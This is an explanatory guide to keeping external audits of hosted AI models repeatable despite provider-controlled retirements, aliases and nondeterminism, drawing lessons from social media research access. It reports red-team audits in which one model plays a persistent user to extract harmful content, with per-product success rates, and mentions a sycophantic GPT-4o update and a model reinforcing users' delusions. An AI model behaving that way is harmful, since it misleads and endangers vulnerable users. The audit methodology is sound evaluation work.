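# Keeping External AI Audits Repeatable When Providers Control Access and Versions

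## What it takes to repeat an external audit

In an external audit of an AI system, someone other than the provider (the company that trains or hosts the system) tests it against a stated standard, such as refusing to help with a crime or treating job applicants alike whatever their names. Each complete run of the test, called a round, describes the system on one date. To learn whether the system has changed since, or whether a law has changed it, the auditor has to run the whole test again. This is difficult because the provider controls whether the auditor still has access and which versions are available.

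Suppose an auditor tests three language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, in late November 2025. The auditor returns with the same questions on 1 December 2026, after a law on such systems has taken effect that summer. Anthropic retired the first model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the day before, and under the rules in its *Model deprecations* every request for it now fails. Google shut down the second, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in March 2026 and pointed its name at a successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the auditor gets answers from a different model. The third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, is still available under the same name, but when Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, gave it the same investment decisions a year apart, its pattern of bias had shifted significantly.

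So far, the auditor can say very little about the law's effect. The law might explain a difference between the rounds, but so might a new model, a new filter or chance.

### How a request reaches a hosted model

The auditor uses the model indirectly, through a program that sends requests to the provider's API, the interface that lets software use a hosted model. Each request contains a model name, the question, a key that identifies the account, and perhaps some settings. The provider's software checks the key and the account's remaining allowance, then a router uses the model name to pick machines to handle the request.

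The provider can add text that the auditor never sees, such as a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) or passages retrieved by a search system. A classifier, typically a separate model that looks for misuse, can block the question or the answer. These components surround the weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that most people mean by "the model".

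All of this together is the serving configuration, which is everything besides the request that shapes an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, also include the hardware and the serving software, and note that providers update these on their own schedules, often without changing the public name. Two people who use the same name at the same moment may reach different configurations, because a provider can vary them by region or account tier, or test a new one on some users first.

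Anthropic is more open than most providers about which layers of its system stay fixed. In *Model IDs and versioning*, the company commits to keeping the weights fixed for the lifetime of a model name but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with minor visible effects. This is a large exception for auditors because, in an audit of whether the system refuses dangerous requests, the classifiers may matter as much as the weights.

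Some evidence suggests that the systems behind a fixed model name change often. OpenAI has attached a code, the system fingerprint, to certain responses and says it identifies the configuration behind them. Over two months in spring 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt from one account 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o returned 37 different codes, the fewest of the six, and the dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so a new code does not necessarily mean different answers.

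In other cases users noticed the change themselves. In April 2025 a training update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model kept its name throughout, and researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

It also matters whether an auditor reaches the model through the app or the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026 but left the API unchanged, as it had announced two weeks earlier (OpenAI, 2026). From then on, an auditor who kept testing GPT-4.1 through the API was testing a model that ChatGPT users could no longer choose.

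### Names, changes and limits

A dated version, or snapshot, is a model name that the provider says refers to one fixed release. For example, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 refers to the GPT-4.1 release of 14 April 2025. An alias is a general name that the provider redirects to newer releases. Google pointed its alias gemini-flash-latest at Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

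Auditors can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias whose target can change. Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the Claude 4.6 generation, yet claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the newest dated release of that model. Google uses "stable" names for models that usually don't change, and gave gemini-3.5-flash as its example. On 8 October 2026, it began sending requests for that name to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

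This rerouting is a replacement, in which a different model takes over a name or a role. A serving change is harder to see, because the provider says the model is the same but alters how it delivers it, for example by putting a stricter safety filter in front of unchanged weights. Facchini calls replacement "product drift" and a serving change "version drift". The distinction is useful, but it depends on what the provider says, and outsiders could not have told which of the two the GPT-4o episode was.

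Deprecation is the announcement that a version will be retired, and retirement is the date after which it is no longer available. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. OpenAI, which calls retirement "shutdown", has scheduled it for 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1. The auditor who returns on 1 December therefore has about six weeks left to test GPT-4.1, the only one of the three models still available.

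Two more terms concern the auditor's account. A rate limit is the provider's cap on requests or text per minute or day. OpenAI applies several caps at once, and the first one the account reaches is the one that applies. With a cap of 20 requests a minute, 20 short questions reach the limit even if the account could still have sent more text. At 60 requests a minute, a round of 5,400 questions takes an hour and a half. The terms of service are the contract the auditor accepts when opening the account, and they set out what both the account holder and the provider may do. Facchini notes, for example, that providers reserve the right to redirect and retire models as they see fit.

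### Three tasks that share a name

People use "repeating the audit" for three different tasks, and each requires something different from the provider.

Sometimes a second team puts the same questions to the same system to check the first team's result. The provider then has to keep the original version running in its original configuration, accept the same settings, and give the second team access. If the provider does all of this, a mismatch means that the first claim was wrong or that the two teams measured differently. If it doesn't, Ristea and Mavroudis argue, nobody can rule out that the system changed between the two audits.

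Providers meet these conditions only in part. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. An auditor with an old account could still re-run a test on them, but a new customer could not verify the result. OpenAI's sales team can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for continued access to a model after its shutdown. Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again eventually, but acknowledges that researchers cannot use them for comparative studies in the meantime.

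A regulator is more likely to want to know whether the system is still the one that passed. To find out, the auditor later sends the same questions to the same model name and looks for differences between the new answers and the stored ones. This requires a good record of the old system's answers, but the old system itself no longer has to exist. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, which, Facchini observes, assumes that the tool stays much the same for that long. The provider has to keep the name in service, keep the auditor's account open, and identify in each response the model that produced it. Without that identification, an auditor who tested gemini-3.7-flash in September 2026 and again in late October could easily report that the model had drifted, when Google had been sending requests for that name to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October.

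The remaining task is to test what users now get in place of the old system. For this, the auditor needs access to the current product and reliable information about which model took over which role. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 to developers who relied on Sonnet 4.5, but they don't have to follow the advice. It also helps a great deal if the provider serves both versions for a while, so that the auditor can test them on the same date with the same questions. Otherwise, the auditor can't separate the effects of the new model from those of everything else that changed in the months between.

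A study of a law may need to audit the current product or a particular model, depending on its claim. Testing the current product can show whether users are better protected than before. Finding out whether a provider changed a particular model in response to the law requires testing that model while it is still available. If a provider retires a badly behaved model a month before the law takes effect and its successor does better, users are better protected even though no model has improved. The provider may also have planned the retirement long before anyone drafted the law.

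### Why answers differ when nothing has changed

The same question can get different answers even when every layer stays the same. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives a 60 per cent probability to a word that starts a helpful reply and 40 per cent to one that starts a refusal, it will refuse about four times in ten. An auditor who asks only once in each round may well record a refusal and then a helpful reply, and wrongly conclude that the system had changed.

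A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the answers should be identical, but in practice they vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. A customer's answer thus depends very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

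Very slight differences can be enough to change a model's answer. Thinking Machines asked an openly available model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran more slowly.

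*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a comparison across several models and types of chip, found that such numerical noise has little effect on tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1 and matters most between 0.2 and 0.8, where the output is uncertain. This is awkward for auditors, because the questions they most want to ask are often borderline.

Providers are withdrawing the option to set temperature to zero. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) provides the best recent measure of how much repeatability remains. Suzuki had models judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, answering "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Each of 70 prompts went to 14 commercial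 services (seven models, each through two routes) in byte-for-byte identical requests, five times on each of two consecutive days. In 12 of the 14 services, the verdict changed on at least one prompt. On one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave all three possible verdicts within a day.

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave different verdicts on two same-day runs of the same prompt about 10 per cent of the time. An auditor who ran the 70 prompts tested once in each of two rounds should therefore expect about seven verdicts to change even if the system stayed the same. The prompts asked the model to judge long technical documents, which is an unusual task, so the rate may not carry over to other audits, but an auditor has no reason to assume it is zero.

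Asking each question many times reduces random variation in the measured refusal rate. If a model refuses a question with probability p each time, the share of refusals in n independent attempts has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and 100 attempts, that is 5 percentage points. The difference between two such rounds has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so chance alone often produces a change as large as 50 refusals to 57.

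The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts made on the same day may not be. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs of each prompt on each of two days, but its verdict on one or two prompts changed between the days. In a one-day test, its verdicts would have looked perfectly stable. An outsider cannot tell whether Google changed something overnight or the service varies from day to day. Auditors should therefore spread the repeats within each round over several days to learn how large a difference between rounds has to be to be meaningful.

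Before making any choices, an auditor planning two rounds can learn from what happened to social media researchers, who depended on companies for access earlier. The auditor then decides what to audit, designs a comparison that can separate the law's effects from other causes, schedules the rounds around retirements and rate limits, and secures permission that will last through the final round. Throughout, the auditor has to keep the questions and scoring fixed and watch for unannounced changes to the model behind the name. The auditor then compares the rounds, which is hardest where the old version is gone, considers the laws and contracts that could make the next repeat easier, and judges how much the results can prove.

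## What happened when social media companies changed researchers' access

For more than a decade, social media researchers worked much as AI auditors do now, sending requests to a company's API and studying the responses. Then the companies closed some of these APIs, restricted others and kept changing the systems behind them. Many researchers could no longer repeat a measurement and compare the results.

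### The end of free access to Twitter

Twitter opened an API in 2006 and made most uses free. By early 2023, academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month for free, according to Sheila Dang's reporting for Reuters that year. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that free access would end. The new basic plan cost $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, a thousandth of what academics could previously collect for free. Enterprise plans, which allowed larger studies, cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes* (2023).

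Researchers can shrink a new study to fit their budget, but shrinking a repeat of an old study changes the measurement. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and civil society researchers, gave the example of the 535 members of the US Congress. A project following all of them on the basic plan could collect about 19 tweets per member per month.

In September 2023 the coalition asked researchers what had happened to their projects, and 167 replied. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, but some of the researchers running them expected trouble collecting new data, which is nearly as bad as cancellation for a before-and-after study. The coalition had emailed the survey to its own members and to academic mailing lists, and people whose projects had collapsed had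 more reason to answer, so the figures are better read as a minimum count of disrupted projects than as a rate for the whole field.

Besides the cost, researchers faced the risk of being sued. In July 2023 the company, by then renamed X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about it, and accused the group of improperly accessing its data. Of the 167 researchers, 104 told the coalition that they worried about legal action over their data or findings. One of them moved a study of how people discuss rape to a different platform, partly for this reason. Proposals for a legal safe harbour are meant to address this fear.

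Some research teams lost access before they had finished collecting data. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified advertisements using a field in Twitter's data that named the application behind each tweet. Twitter then removed the field and ended the researchers' free access. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) studied informal polls that Twitter users ran during the 2016 and 2020 US elections. The researchers had the polls from both years, but to infer the politics of the people who interacted with the polls, they also needed to know whom those people followed. They had left part of that collection for later, and when the API closed, they had this information for only one of their three datasets, which covered 2020.

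European Union law now entitles researchers to public data from the largest platforms, but the platforms still decide on the applications. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, collected 180 survey responses and interviewed 19 researchers about getting this data. Of 31 respondents who had applied to X, the company had accepted nine and refused nine, and most of the others were still waiting. TikTok had accepted none of the 21 respondents who had applied to it. One doctoral student had used earlier versions of Twitter's API to study how people talk about climate change, and applied for access to do similar work on politicians. X refused, saying the application was incomplete or lacked detail. An auditor can't assume that permission for the first round will carry over to the second, even when the project has hardly changed.

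### CrowdTangle and the tool that replaced it

Meta's case is less clear-cut, because the company offered a replacement. CrowdTangle was a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta bought it in 2016 and made it free, and newsrooms, election observers and academics built monitoring systems on top of it. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, although more than 170 people and organisations had signed a letter asking it to wait until January. The closure notice, *CrowdTangle* (2024), directs researchers to the Meta Content Library, which Meta says it designed to meet new transparency rules while protecting privacy.

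*Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*, a 2024 comparison in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that Meta's replacement tool improves on CrowdTangle by showing how many people viewed a post and including comments. But it restricts exports and does not let users track how a post performs over time, and most news outlets cannot apply for access. According to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool*, tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle, while Meta had reportedly admitted only several hundred researchers to the replacement.

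Switching tools can interrupt a repeated measurement, even when the new tool is better. The Canadian Media Ecosystem Observatory, which tracks political discussion across several platforms, had collected Facebook posts since early 2022. Its software could not work with the Content Library because Meta makes researchers run their programs inside a secure environment. The observatory's Facebook series therefore stops on the day CrowdTangle closed, and *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) lists August 2024 to January 2025 as a gap to fill later. For Instagram, the team switched to a scraper, a program that reads the web pages directly. The team has seen no systematic discrepancy so far, but its Instagram data from before and after August 2024 come from different tools.

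Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared what platforms show users with what their official research tools provide. They set up one automated account on Instagram and one on TikTok, had them browse mostly political material during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, and recorded every post the platforms recommended, more than 4,000 in total. They then searched for the same posts through the research tools and found about 75 per cent of the TikTok posts and 50 per cent of the Instagram posts.

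Much of the Instagram shortfall came from a rule about audience size. Meta gave researchers full access only to accounts above a minimum number of followers, and it lowered that minimum twice within about a year. Bekavac and Mayer applied each version of the rule to the posts their Instagram account had seen:

| Rule in force | Minimum followers | Share of posts within the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 November 2024 | 25,000 | 50.65% |
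| From 11 November 2024 | 1,000 | 88.55% |
| From 10 November 2025 | 100 | 97.53% |

A researcher who counted certain posts in a feed like this one in October 2024 and again in December 2025 would have found almost twice as many the second time, even if nothing on Instagram had changed. The exact figures come from a single account during an election, but any change in coverage creates the same problem. Each time Meta improved the data, it also made the data no longer comparable with earlier rounds.

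Collecting the earlier period again under the new rule only partly solves the problem, because posts disappear. When Bekavac and Mayer checked their TikTok posts on 4 March 2025, about a week after the collection ended, 23 per cent were no longer available. The loss was 46 per cent among political posts and 21 per cent among the rest. A researcher who reconstructs an election campaign afterwards will therefore find less political content than users saw.

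Researchers are also not allowed to keep everything they first collected. TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available through its research tool. Meta sends out lists of posts to delete and suspends the access of researchers who don't comply. As a result, the first round of data keeps shrinking while researchers wait to collect the second. Bekavac and Mayer think this makes it doubtful that researchers can do valid long-term studies with these tools.

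The tools can also give different answers to the same request. One researcher interviewed by Mimizuka and colleagues asked TikTok's API for a politician's videos from a single month and got ten, although the politician's profile showed twelve. When the researcher repeated the request, the API returned nine. Language models also vary between identical requests.

### A feed that changed during the experiment

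In other cases, researchers kept their access, but the system they were studying changed. The best-known example is an experiment on Facebook's news feed that Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. The experiment was part of a large collaboration between Meta's researchers and outside academics on the 2020 US election.

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group of consenting Facebook users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm picks and orders the posts. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, but that the two groups did not differ significantly in political polarisation. Many readers took the first result as good news about the algorithm, because it seemed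 to keep untrustworthy sources out.

Around the election, however, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the control group had therefore received an unusual version of the feed for part of the experiment.

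To estimate the effect of the emergency changes, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that records how often users viewed links to news sites. They classified the sites as trustworthy or untrustworthy using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sites' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower than in the rest of the year around the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of that gap.

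The low period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes cut the control group's untrustworthy share by 24 per cent on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, a rough calculation puts the gap under the usual algorithm at about 32 per cent instead of 41. If the changes had the same effect throughout the experiment, the gap would have been about 22 per cent. In both cases, the algorithmic feed would still have had a smaller untrustworthy share than the chronological feed.

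These figures depend on assumptions that nobody outside Meta can check. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them. The news also changed after the election, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate. They also note that the public does not know when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each one did.

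Guess and colleagues replied that the emergency changes limit how far their result generalises but do not invalidate the experiment. They are right that the experiment is still valid, because Meta assigned users to the two feeds at random and ran both over the same weeks. The comparison therefore measures the difference between a chronological feed and the algorithm Facebook was using at the time. Their article had also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

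But most readers of the study wanted to know what Facebook's algorithm usually does, not what it did for a few months in an emergency, and answering that depends mostly on whether the findings generalise. Readers also needed to know about the changes to judge this limitation for themselves. Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, as good practice requires, but Bagchi and colleagues observe that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms.

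Repeating the experiment would not settle the matter. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can replicate it, because Facebook and Instagram have already changed so much since 2020. Instagram, for instance, moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021.

An audit that compares two dates provides weaker evidence than this experiment did. Guess and colleagues compared two groups over the same weeks, so events that affected both feeds equally cancelled out. Without a second group, a temporary safety measure active in only one round becomes part of the measured difference. If the provider tightens its filters for an election and the auditor's second round falls in the same month, the auditor will wrongly attribute the filters' effect to the law under study.

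### Data that were wrong from the start

Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018, gave academics Facebook data on the links users saw, clicked and shared. In September 2021, The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* revealed that the data covered only the roughly half of Facebook's US users who engaged with political pages enough for the company to detect their leanings. Researchers had been using the data for about two years.

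The missing half consisted of the people with the least visible interest in politics, so a study of how Americans come across false news had left them out. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, reported that Facebook apologised to about three dozen researchers on a conference call and that the error affected the findings of an unknown number of papers.

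Anyone who repeated the analyses on the same files would have got the same wrong results. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* recounts that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the mistake by comparing the files with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published that August. Researchers had no second source to compare the data with until Facebook happened to publish that report. Facebook blamed a technical error, and there is no need to suspect anything worse.

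### Checking YouTube's promises

Some repeat audits did succeed. In mid-2019, Hussein and colleagues measured how much misinformation YouTube showed to people who had been watching conspiracy videos. YouTube then pledged to do better. In March 2021, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues repeated much of the test to see whether anything had improved (*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, 2021).

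They used bots, programs that log in and behave like viewers. Each bot worked on a conspiracy theory about one of five subjects, such as vaccines or the moon landing. It watched 40 videos that promoted the theory, searching YouTube after every second one, and recorded the search results and recommendations. It then watched 40 videos that debunked the theory, to see whether the recommendations recovered. The team ran ten bots per subject because identical bots did not always get the same recommendations.

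To make the rounds comparable, Tomlein and colleagues reused the 2019 study's subjects, all its available starting videos, some of its search terms and its scoring method. A video scored 1 if it promoted the theory, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it was neutral, so a list of recommendations scored between −1 and 1. They also rescored the videos that the earlier team had labelled, and measured agreement on a standard scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The new scorers' agreement was 0.815 with one another but only 0.688 with the old labels. This difference in how the teams judged videos could by itself create small differences between the rounds.

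Overall, there was no improvement. The average score went from −0.46 to −0.42 for search results and from −0.07 to −0.04 for recommendations, both very slightly worse and neither statistically significant. Changes within individual subjects were larger. For bots that had watched anti-vaccination videos, the next recommendation was a debunking video 77 per cent of the time in the earlier audit but only 19 per cent in 2021, while moon landing recommendations improved.

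This is strong evidence that YouTube's pledges had not produced a general improvement for such viewers. It is weaker evidence about what YouTube had done, because the available videos had also changed. The pandemic had brought many new videos about vaccines, and some results for "chemtrails", the supposed poisoning of the public by aircraft, were about a Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title. YouTube might have improved its algorithm while new videos cancelled out the gains, or it might have changed very little. The bots' observations from outside YouTube could not distinguish between these possibilities.

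The methods also differed. The 2019 study used one run per subject and 20 videos, and searched only after all the watching was done. A follow-up, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022), added machine-generated labels to the same recordings from March 2021. This allowed a fuller analysis but was not a third round.

The repeat was possible because it needed little from YouTube. The bots used ordinary accounts in an ordinary browser, and the 2019 team had published its videos and labels. Such repeats still take a lot of work. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues reran audits of TikTok's recommendations more than three years after the first of them. This took about nine person-months over five months, and they had to rewrite the software because TikTok's web pages had changed so much.

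Their results also differed from the earlier ones. Following an account had the strongest influence on what TikTok recommended in the older work, but in 2025 watching a video did. The algorithm may not have changed, though. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their bots' data from TikTok, they found that the recommender may not have taken the bots' likes and follows into account in some of the tests, and that the follow button on the website did not seem to work even for accounts that weren't bots. Without that data, they might never have learned this.

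### What carries over to AI services

An AI auditor has one great advantage over these researchers because asking questions produces new data. The auditor doesn't need an archive of other people's posts, so minimum follower counts and users' deletions don't matter. Anyone with a working account can ask a model the same 500 questions in both rounds and keep the answers.

Auditors can also narrow down the cause of a change more easily with a language model that can't search the web than with YouTube, where recommendations depended on both the algorithm and recent uploads. If the model's answers to identical requests shift by more than chance would explain, something in the serving configuration has changed, even if the auditor can't tell what. If the model can search the web, the auditor has the same difficulty as Tomlein and colleagues, because new material on the web may also change the answers.

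AI auditors are at a great disadvantage compared with social media researchers when they study the past. Bagchi and colleagues could investigate the Facebook feed of autumn 2020 years later because Meta had recorded what users viewed and shared those records with researchers. Even without such records, many old posts stay public. But if nobody asked a model a particular question before it was retired, outsiders have no way to get its answer. Although people post their chatbot conversations online, they choose the striking ones, which are poor evidence of how often a model refuses or gets something wrong.

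The first round of an audit should therefore collect more data than its own analysis requires. The election-poll researchers could not go back for the information they had left for later, and an auditor who thinks of a better question after a model is retired will not be able to ask it. While the model is available, it takes little extra effort to ask more questions, or to store each complete response with its date, settings and any identifying codes instead of only the final score.

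AI companies also face some different commercial pressures from Twitter, which earned nothing from the academics who used its free API. They sell API access to businesses, so they have a strong reason to keep the service open, and an auditor can usually buy the same access as any other customer. But the companies have much less reason to keep an old version running for a few researchers, or to tolerate an account that sends thousands of questions about crime.

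The Social Science One error showed that data from a provider can be wrong. The model name or system fingerprint in a response can be wrong too, and only the provider can verify it. Giglietto could compare Facebook's files with a published report. For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent is a set of answers the auditor has stored. Comparing them with new answers can reveal a change that isn't reflected in the label.

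## Choosing what to audit: a dated version, a developer service or a consumer app

Before writing any questions, an auditor has to decide which system the result will describe. "ChatGPT refuses such requests" could refer to one dated version reached through the API, whatever model an alias currently points to, or the consumer app. These can behave very differently. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) obtained harmful content from ChatGPT in 62 per cent of attempts through the API and 38 per cent in the app. An auditor who used the API in the first round and the app in the second could have reported a large improvement even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

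### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis offer a way to judge whether a later auditor can still find the system an earlier claim described. Their definition has three parts. The identifier is a label, such as a model's name. The resolution is the procedure that leads from the label to an actual configuration. The context is the range of dates, places and users over which people will rely on the claim.

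In their notation, r(i; c) is the configuration that identifier i leads to on occasion c, or ⊥ if it leads nowhere. The reference is stable over a context C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A claim is bound if its reference leads somewhere and is stable over the context in which people will use the claim. Otherwise it is unbound. An unbound claim may be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can use the identifier to get back to that system.

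An auditor can bind a claim to a software file by publishing the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents that changes if even one character of the file changes. If an auditor reports a flaw in a program this way, anyone with a copy ten years later can compute its hash and see whether it matches. The result doesn't depend on who checks, when or where, so the claim stays bound for as long as a copy survives.

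Suppose the auditor reports that gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 refuses 90 per cent of a set of requests, and a regulator wants to rely on this for a year. The identifier is the model name, which OpenAI's router resolves in a way the auditor cannot inspect. The context is a year of requests from every region and type of account. The claim is bound only if the router sends all these requests to the same configuration, and the many fingerprint codes that OpenAI returned for this name suggest that it does not. After the shutdown on 14 January 2027, the name will no longer resolve to any model.

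Taken literally, this standard would make almost every claim about a hosted model unbound, because the configuration includes the hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis count only "materially different" configurations as a failure, which leaves the auditor to decide what is material. In an audit of refusals, a new safety classifier is clearly material, while a new batch of chips probably isn't. The auditor can also narrow the context. A claim about one account in Toronto during one week is much easier to defend than one about all Canadian users for a year, but a regulator usually needs the broader claim.

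### Four things an auditor can test

| Object | Question it answers | How long the auditor can repeat the test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated version | How does this release behave, and has that changed? | Until the provider retires it | The app's instructions, filters and memory |
| Alias | What do developers who use this name get now? | As long as the name exists, though the model behind it changes | The app's additions, and often the reason for a change |
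| Consumer app | What do users get? | As long as the product exists, though each update replaces the old configuration | The cause of a change |
| Self-hosted open weights | How does this model behave on this set-up? | As long as the auditor keeps the files and can run them | Everything a provider adds around the model |

A dated version is the easiest hosted system to test twice, but its name may not include a date, as with Anthropic's recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the model's default snapshot as gpt-6-astra, with no date.

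OpenAI has a model alias meant to follow ChatGPT, and its *Chat Latest* page describes the alias as the latest "Instant" model used in the app. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records an update to the alias on 24 June. On 7 October, OpenAI updated it again and described it as the latest model for ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. That list omits free users, so an auditor who had been using the alias to represent them would need to reconsider whether it still does.

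Such updates can change behaviour substantially. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier alias of this kind, gpt-5-chat-latest, with simulated users who were drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. In August 2025, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion outweighed helpful behaviour such as suggesting professional help by about ten to one. In October, with the same starting prompts and grading model, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour.

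An auditor can avoid this problem by self-hosting a model whose developer publishes the weights. The auditor can download the weights, record their hash and run them on a private machine, but should also keep the serving software, because the hash doesn't cover it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Renting an open model from a hosting company loses much of the advantage of self-hosting because, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, the host may serve a compressed or otherwise altered model under the same name.

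### The McGill audit of four chatbots

On 10 June 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would place safety duties on consumer chatbots. Two weeks later, Steel and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal published an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. They tested the chatbots on six of the bill's seven categories of harm, leaving out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons.

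The team defined ten kinds of harmful output and tried to obtain each one in English and in French, three times per language through each product's API and three times through its app. Meta AI had no public API, so the team tested only its app. One language model played a determined user for up to 20 turns, and another judged whether the chatbot had fully provided the harmful content. The tests produced 420 valid runs, 60 for each API or app tested, and the chatbots provided the content in 145 of them.

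| Product | Harmful content through the API | Harmful content in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

ChatGPT's gap is 37 runs out of 60 against 23, which is more than chance would usually produce. It may come from a difference in models rather than from the app's safeguards. The API runs used GPT-5.3-chat. The app gave the team's free account a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, 93 per cent of the time and the more powerful GPT-5.5 the other 7 per cent, sometimes switching between them in the middle of a conversation.

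Steel and colleagues chose GPT-5.3-chat because its capability lies between those of the two models in the app. This was a sensible compromise, but the team could not tell whether the app's safeguards or its models caused the gap. They never saw ChatGPT's app block a conversation outright, so that kind of safeguard is a less likely explanation, but hidden instructions or less noticeable filters remain possible. They also reached the API through OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests to providers or other hosts, and its routing could have contributed to the gap.

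The Claude comparison was cleaner because the team tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through both the API and the app. Haiku produced the harmful content once through the API and four times in the app, too few cases to say that the two differed.

The mixture of models in an app can strongly affect the result of a repeat audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time on the smaller model and 10 per cent on the more powerful one. If the powerful model handles 7 per cent of conversations, the overall rate is about 38 per cent. If OpenAI raised that share to half, the rate would fall to 25 per cent. Users would be better protected, but an auditor could wrongly attribute the drop to new safeguards.

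Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash during the audit, and the team repeated all its API tests on the new model. The overall success rate barely changed, from 58 to 62 per cent, but the rates for individual categories moved in opposite directions. Attempts to obtain content encouraging self-harm succeeded in 10 of 12 runs on the old model and 4 of 12 on the new one. For the bullying of children, successes rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The samples are small, but a stable overall rate may hide large changes in the harms a law is meant to prevent.

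Bill C-34 would regulate the product that Canadians use, and Steel and colleagues argue that this includes the company's choice of which model to serve, so an auditor studying the law has good reason to test the app. But the app gives the auditor the least control over the model and the least chance of finding the same configuration a year later. GPT-5.3-chat would be easier to retest, provided OpenAI still offered it, but the result might describe a model that no free user of the app receives.

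### Why an API test cannot replace an app test

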